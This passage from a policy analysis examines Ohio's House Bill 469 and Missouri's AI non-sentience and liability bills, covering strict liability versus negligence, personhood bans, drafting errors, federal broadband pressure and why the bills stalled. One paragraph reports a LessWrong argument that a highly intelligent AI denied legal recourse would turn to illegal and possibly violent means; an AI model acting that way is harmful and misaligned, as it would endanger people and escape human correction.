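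The breadth matters more if "responsibility" means strict liability. Suppose a satnav sends a careful driver down a private road, and the car's weight cracks a drain. The driver would owe nothing under a negligence rule, as today, but under strict liability would have to pay for the drain as the user of an AI system whose recommendation caused harm.

Scott also found the duty to "prioritize" safety too abstract and suggested requiring companies to disclose how they modelled risk during development. Courts have many decades of decisions to guide them in applying open-ended standards such as reasonable care, but they have no comparable guidance on prioritising safety mechanisms. Disclosures would also help claimants under a negligence rule by showing which dangers the developer had foreseen.

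### Speech and start-ups

The Consumer Choice Center argues that small creators and start-ups might avoid tools that could produce controversial or defamatory material, because owners and users would be responsible for any AI output. This objection is weak if the clause only requires reasonable care. People who publish a false and damaging statement can already be liable for it, whatever tool they used to write it, and a statement is not a legal injury just because it is controversial.

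Reading the responsibility clause to impose strict liability would create a constitutional problem. The US Supreme Court has held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least where the statement concerns a matter of public interest. In such cases, a court would have to read a fault requirement into the clause. The group also cites a ruling that computer code can be protected speech, but the clause does not forbid anyone to publish code.

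The Consumer Choice Center predicts that investors and researchers will prefer states with lighter regulation, such as Utah. It offers no figures, and Utah is an awkward example because it has both a personhood ban and a rule against blaming generative AI. The group's point about the duty of oversight is better. Because "proper oversight" is undefined, a cautious company might collect more user data to prove that it had control, which large companies could afford more easily than start-ups.

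### Can legislators tell courts who is liable?

Sarah Berry, a private individual, wrote to the Missouri House to oppose House Bill 1769, Amato's 2026 refiling. She argued that courts already decide negligence, shares of fault and veil-piercing case by case, and that legislators would violate the separation of powers by fixing the outcome in advance. She cited a Missouri Supreme Court decision.

The decision does not support Berry. In *State Ex Rel. Diehl v. O'Malley*, Wolff (2003) held that Kathleen Diehl had a right to a jury in her suit against her former employer for age and sex discrimination and retaliation. He reasoned that Missouri's constitution preserves the right to a jury as it stood in 1820 and that her claim resembled the damages suits of that time. The opinion does not address whether legislators may change the law of negligence. It even counts against Berry's argument, since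 Wolff treats claims created by statute as ordinary and gives wrongful death as an example.

In a later medical malpractice case, the court upheld a legislative cap on damages under the same jury clause. The majority said legislators may abolish common-law claims, according to the Institute for Justice's *State Con Law Case of the Week*. Legislators who can abolish a claim can presumably also adjust it for AI. The Missouri bill would still leave courts and juries to decide whether a defendant was careless, whether a defect caused the harm and whether a company had deliberately underfunded its subsidiary.

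### Does the liability rule need the declaration of non-sentience?

The Ohio bill's liability sections would work the same way without its declaration that AI systems are non-sentient. In the Ohio General Assembly text, those sections contain no reference to sentience or consciousness, and one of them separately provides that an AI system cannot bear liability. Existing law also does not tie personhood to sentience, since corporations are legal persons without being sentient, and cows can suffer but cannot be sued.

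The declaration might help establish causation. In negligence law, another person's free and deliberate act can break the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. If a garage leaves the keys in a customer's car and a thief uses it to run somebody over on purpose, the garage may not have to pay. A company could argue that an autonomous AI system's decision also breaks the link. The declaration would make that argument harder, but California's law addresses it directly, without taking a position on what AI systems feel.

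Scott wanted the bill to refer to "consciousness" instead of "sentience". He reasoned that animals are sentient but nobody considers them rational decision makers, whereas consciousness suggests autonomy, reflective thought and self-awareness. The change would achieve little, because the bill's next sentence already denies that AI systems have consciousness or self-awareness. Many philosophers also use "consciousness" for any kind of experience, including an animal's pain, so the word would not single out rational decision makers as he wants. He also suggested that AI systems should regularly disclose that they are not human, as the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, would require. That would do more for users whom a chatbot might mislead.

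People concerned about the moral status of AI object to the declaration itself. The LessWrong post *Ohio House Bill 469* argues that nobody can measure sentience objectively, so Claggett cannot know that current systems lack it, or that all future ones will. If a future system could suffer, the bill would leave it no way to ask a court for relief. The post warns that a highly intelligent system in that position would turn to illegal and possibly violent means. The directors of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, writing in News From The States, contrast the bill with the model law on brain death, which relies on scientific indicators that experts frequently review. They write that no amount of testing could establish that an AI system was conscious under the Ohio bill.

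Declaring AI non-sentient would probably have little effect at first. The LessWrong post describes a search of Ohio and federal statutes for terms such as "consciousness" and "self-awareness" that found nothing relevant. The personhood ban would prevent AI systems from suing even without the declaration, and Utah and Idaho have adopted such bans without declaring AI non-sentient. The declaration would matter more if Ohio later passed a law protecting sentient beings in general, because AI systems would be excluded whatever the evidence showed. Future legislators could repeal the declaration if the evidence changed.

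## What happened to the bills in Ohio and Missouri?

Neither Ohio nor Missouri has enacted any version of the bills. Ohio's bill had three hearings in autumn 2025 and then stalled in committee. Missouri's 2025 bill died without a hearing, and legislators rewrote its liability rule several times in the 2026 session. One rewrite passed the state Senate on 6 May 2026, but a House committee unanimously rejected it six days later.

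### Ohio

The Ohio House sent the bill to Claggett's own Technology and Innovation Committee on 1 October 2025, according to the Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Status*. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists the witnesses at each hearing. Claggett presented the bill on 21 October, Steinhauser and Crisp supported it on 4 November, and TechNet opposed it on 13 November. Scott and Stephanie Stock, of Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom, also testified on 13 November as "interested parties", the label for witnesses who register neither for nor against a bill.

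By June 2026 the committee had not held a fourth hearing or voted on the bill. Committee chairs largely control which bills come to a vote, so opposition from the chair cannot explain the delay. Claggett may have lacked the votes, or he may have been waiting for the amendments he had promised, including a narrower definition of AI.

The Ohio bill will lapse unless it clears the committee, passes both chambers and reaches the governor before the 136th General Assembly ends on 31 December 2026. Ohio does not carry bills over into the next General Assembly, so a legislator would have to reintroduce it in 2027 to revive it. Trau reported in November that Ohio was unlikely to pass any AI regulation by the end of the year.

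### Missouri's House substitute

Amato introduced Missouri's 2025 bill in February, but House leaders did not send it to the Emerging Issues Committee until 15 May. The bill died the next day, according to BillTrack50.

The 2026 bills from Miller and Amato started out with the 2025 wording and got much further. The Emerging Issues Committee held a hearing on 2 February, merged the two bills and approved a rewritten text by 10 votes to 0 on 25 February, according to PolicyRisk's *Establishes the "AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act"*. In the Senate, Nicola put similar liability provisions into his Senate Bill 1012, which went through several versions of its own. The main differences are these:

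| | 2025 bill | House substitute | Senate committee substitute | Senate-passed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for harm | Owner or user | Deployer or user | Owner or user | Whoever is liable under existing law |
| Blaming the AI | Void if the AI alone is blamed | Same | Same, and "emergent behavior" is no excuse | Contracts may not blame the AI alone; professionals may not blame it at all |
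| Veil-piercing | Three grounds | None | Three grounds | General ban on evading responsibility |
| Punitive damages | Not mentioned | Barred if the company followed a risk standard | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Missouri's *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* replaces "owner" with "deployer". The new word changes little by itself, because a deployer is still anyone who creates, controls, deploys, operates or otherwise exercises authority over an AI system.

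That breadth weakens the substitute's exemption for open-source software. People who release an AI system free of charge, under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, no longer count as its "developer". But they created the system, so they may count as its deployer and owe the same duty of oversight. A court would probably try to give the exemption some effect by holding that they do not deploy the copies other people run. Because the exemption depends on the price and the licence, whatever the developer's motive, a large company could use it for a model that it gives away to attract customers to its paid services.

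The substitute protects deployers more than the 2025 bill protected owners. The 2025 bill protected only developers and manufacturers when somebody else misused a system. Under the substitute, a user's misuse does not make the deployer liable either, unless the claimant proves negligence or a design defect. However, the sentence making "the deployer or user" responsible for harm still covers "misused" systems, so the two provisions conflict. The most likely way to reconcile them is to hold users liable for their own misuse and deployers only for theirs. On that reading, the substitute is closer to a negligence rule than the 2025 bill was.

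The same subsection contains an obvious mistake. It ends a list of protections with "nor shall wrongdoing by the developer impute liability to the developer". Taken literally, developers would not be liable for their own wrongdoing, which would contradict the rest of the subsection. The drafters presumably meant to write "deployer" in one of the two places, but the choice matters a great deal:

- If the first word is wrong, the sentence protects developers from liability for what deployers do.
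- If the second word is wrong, it protects deployers from liability for what developers do.

The first correction is somewhat more plausible. The 2025 bill shielded developers from wrongdoing by "the user or owner", and without this correction the substitute drops the part about owners. The official summary from the Missouri House of Representatives repeats the mistake, so it would not help a court choose a correction.

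### A risk standard as a partial defence

The substitute's largest change concerns oversight, which the 2025 bill left undefined. A developer or deployer demonstrates "proper oversight" by following Missouri's standards for AI risk management, which must be based on the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Where Missouri has no standard, following the latest version of NIST's framework is enough.

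NIST published the framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations on governing, mapping, measuring and managing the risks of their AI systems. It sets no minimum standard, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different levels of danger. A jury would have to decide whether a company that had filled in the right documents had really followed the framework.

Companies that comply are also exempt from criminal liability and from punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, even in cases of "gross negligence", meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. A compliant company could probably still be negligent in some other way and have to compensate the victim in full. If compliance were a complete defence to negligence, the company would owe no punitive damages anyway, and the exemption would make little sense.

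In the freezer example, the subsidiary would still owe the fish wholesaler $200,000 if the jury found it negligent, even if it had followed the framework closely. But the wholesaler would have a harder time collecting, because the substitute drops the veil-piercing clause. The email about keeping the subsidiary short of cash would help only as far as Missouri's ordinary veil-piercing law allows.

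Like the 2025 bill, the substitute defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term. Its new definition is unprogrammed behaviour that appears to mimic human sentience. The substitute also defines "end-user" without using it, because the liability provisions refer only to a "user".

The House Rules – Administrative Committee approved the substitute by 9 votes to 0 on 30 March. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists no later action, and the House never voted on it. The session ended on 15 May, according to MGA's *Adjourned* (2026).

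### Senate Bill 1012 in committee

Senate Bill 1012 began as a bill on political advertising and deepfakes. Nicola added the liability provisions from his Senate Bill 1474 at a hearing on 9 February. The only witness, Alexander Bischoff, was chief technology officer of a Missouri company that builds AI platforms. According to GovTech, he praised the framework but asked senators not to "over-legislate".

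The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* keeps the 2025 responsibility clause and adds two sentences. The first bars anyone from avoiding liability by "attributing causation solely to the autonomous or emergent behavior of an AI system". This version comes closest to covering harm that nobody programmed or expected, but the new sentence bars only an argument about causation, so a company could still deny that it was negligent.

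The second sentence voids any contract term that assigns responsibility exclusively to an AI system. An airline could not use its website's terms to make its chatbot solely responsible for wrong answers. Two companies could still agree on which of them would pay for a failure, because neither would be assigning responsibility to the AI.

This version also made the duty of oversight more definite, requiring it to be "reasonable and documented", consistent with accepted industry standards and proportionate to the foreseeable risks. Owners also had to document their testing, which partly meets Crisp's request in Ohio for records that a victim could use in court. Incident reports would go to the attorney general and would cover violations of "legally protected rights", so stolen data would be more likely to count than under the 2025 bill. Companies that customise other people's models would also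 become "developers" if they fine-tune or retrain a system in a way that changes its capabilities, risks or intended uses, as would anyone else who does so.

### Federal pressure and broadband money

When the full Senate took up the bill on 30 March, much of the debate was about rural internet access. President Trump had signed a December 2025 executive order creating an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court. He also indicated that states with overly burdensome AI laws would be ineligible for certain leftover money from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Missouri's allocation was $1.7 billion and its approved plan required $814 million, which left about $900 million at stake, according to the Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026).

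Sen. Jamie Burger, a rural Republican, read the whole order aloud and asked Nicola to respond. Nicola answered that "an executive order is not law". He was right that the order could not strike down a Missouri statute, and Congress had passed no AI law that the statute might contradict. But he did not address the broadband money, which the administration might withhold without first winning a lawsuit. Sen. Jason Bean, another rural Republican, said the bill was not worth that risk. Nicola told the Missouri Independent that the broadband money was the main source of opposition, and that he would ask the White House for its view of the bill.

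It was unclear whether Missouri would get the $900 million without the bill, or lose it by passing the bill. Federal officials had postponed their guidance on how states could spend the leftover funds, and a US Senate bill would have returned the funds to the Treasury. No one had established that a liability clause would count as onerous, either. Moon, who sponsored a parallel bill, told a committee in March that his version did not go against Trump's wishes, KBIA reports.

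Burger also argued that a state law would achieve little because AI companies could "just go across state lines". This is a better argument against licensing or inspection than against liability, because people injured in Missouri can often sue a company there even if it has moved its office to Illinois.

### What did the Senate pass?

The Missouri Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026) records that Nicola withdrew his first floor version on 30 April and offered a second. Senators removed the section on deepfakes and added a rule that an AI system may not identify itself as male or female. They rejected an amendment from Burger that would have let only AI systems calculate property tax assessments.

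The Missouri Senate passed the bill on 6 May by 20 votes to 10, with four senators absent, according to its journal. Fourteen Republicans and six Democrats voted for it. A bill needs 18 votes in the 34-seat chamber, so it could not have passed without Democratic support. Burger, Bean and Moon voted no, although Moon had sponsored his own version of the liability rule. Moon also opposed most of the spending bills that day.

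The Missouri bill, as passed by the Senate, would treat an AI system as a product under the state's product liability and consumer protection laws, according to the Missouri Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2026). This classification could not "create or expand civil liability" beyond what other statutes or the common law already provide. A separate subsection would apply the same limit to the whole AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, one of the bill's three parts.

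The limit means the product classification would have very little effect. If Missouri's courts would already treat an AI system as a product, the classification changes nothing. If they would not, it would allow claims that victims cannot bring today, which the limit forbids. The limit forbids expanding liability as well as creating it, so a claimant would have a weak argument that it rules out only new kinds of lawsuit and that legislators must have meant the classification to have some effect. The classification could still persuade a judge who thought existing law was unclear and wanted confirmation that it covered software.

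Most of the other liability provisions restate existing law. End users are liable for harm as if they had not used AI, so the careful driver whose satnav leads to a cracked drain would owe nothing. Doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals are likewise responsible for mistakes they make with AI's help, and cannot shift fault to the system "in whole or in part". The fiscal note does not mention the 2025 clause that made owners and users responsible for any harm. Because of the limit on new liability, a court could not use the Act to impose strict liability where existing law requires negligence.

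The Act's remaining effects would mainly be outside claims for damages. Licensing authorities could discipline professionals who let an AI system make their decisions. Companies would have to tell customers when they were dealing with an AI system, and could not advertise one as a licensed professional. Settlements could not include non-disclosure terms, which would make it harder for a company to keep an AI-related injury secret.

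The limit did not cover the bill's separate section on companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. That section gave injured users a new right to sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

### Objections to the liability provisions

The House sent the Senate's bill to the Emerging Issues Committee, which had approved the House substitute by 10 votes to 0 in February. Nobody had spoken against the earlier bills at that committee's hearing, but several organisations opposed the Senate's bill at the hearing on 12 May, three days before the session ended.

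NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses, made the most detailed case against the liability provisions. Bos (2026) argued in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* that the provisions exposed AI companies to "unlimited" damages for harm they could not foresee. A company that updated a model's safety features might become its "developer" and then be liable for every later consequence. Bos called the product classification "fatal to the bill" because product liability law developed for physical goods that fail predictably, while AI systems can behave in ways nobody programmed.

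Bos does not mention the limit on new liability, which answers most of this charge. Meeting the definition of a developer would not in itself make a company liable. A claimant would still need a ground that existing law recognises, and a company already exposed to a product liability claim would face it with or without the bill. The charge would be stronger against the Senate committee substitute, which contained the broad responsibility clause without the limit. The remaining complaint is about uncertainty, since the bill calls AI a product without the usual consequences, and companies would have to pay lawyers to argue over what that means.

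Bos also wrote that the bill would prohibit the contractual limits on liability that companies use to share risk and obtain insurance. The fiscal note describes a much narrower rule, which voids only terms that make an AI system exclusively responsible. She also overstated her objection to the clause on labels, arguing that companies that invest in safety would get no credit for it. Like its 2025 counterpart, the clause only stops companies from relying on a label, so they could still cite their safety tests.

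Jared Hankinson of the Missouri Chamber of Commerce and Industry complained of drafting errors and filler language, the Columbia Missourian reports. The Senate committee's version contained at least one such error. Under its ban on personhood, no government entity shall grant an AI system legal status "nor be considered to possess consciousness", which grammatically denies consciousness to the government. The fiscal note describes the later text as denying it to AI systems. Hankinson had also told senators in March that unclear definitions in Moon's bill would invite lawsuits and deter investment in Missouri. The limit on new liability reduces that risk but does not remove it, because people can still file weak claims.

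Joe Lakin, who runs a St. Louis technology company, also argued in The Missouri Times that the definition of AI covered most modern business software, so the liability provisions would put small firms at risk for using ordinary tools. Under the Senate-passed text, a small firm's liability for a mistake would be much the same whether or not its software counted as AI.

### Objections to the rest of the bill

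Lakin worried mainly about disclosure, where the breadth of the definition matters more. He argued that a salesperson with a customer database open during a call might have to tell the customer about it. Competitors in Texas or Tennessee would have no such duty, and customers might suspect the Missouri firm of hiding something.

Several of NetChoice's strongest objections also did not concern who pays for AI-caused harm. Bos argued that no technology can reliably detect every sign of suicidal thinking in a conversation, and that the definition of a companion chatbot could include a friendly customer-service bot. She warned that damages of $1,000 per violation could cost a platform with millions of users billions of dollars. Damages could reach that level only if a great many users were harmed, because the bill limited lawsuits to people injured by a violation. But this part of the bill did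 create new liability, so her concern about cost was better founded here than in her criticism of the Act. She also objected that most of the bill would take effect on 28 August, only months later. The House substitute would have given companies with a compliance plan until March 2027.

Camellia Peterson of Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for less government regulation, criticised both halves of the bill. She told the committee that it combined unrelated mandates, liability standards and speech restrictions, and that nobody could tell how the state would enforce them.

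Nicola replied that the bill was "not anti-innovation" and would keep powerful tools under human control. The committee rejected it unanimously the same afternoon. The Columbia Missourian did not report the members' reasons. The liability provisions are unlikely to fully explain the vote, since in February the committee had backed a text that was arguably harsher on companies that deploy AI. By the May vote, the bill also regulated chatbots, elections and the professions, and it faced organised opposition. The session had three days left.

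FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence* lists the committee's "Do Not Pass" vote as the last action on Senate Bill 1012. Missouri does not carry bills over between sessions, so any successor has to start as a new bill. Legislators could begin filing for the 2027 session on 1 December 2026.
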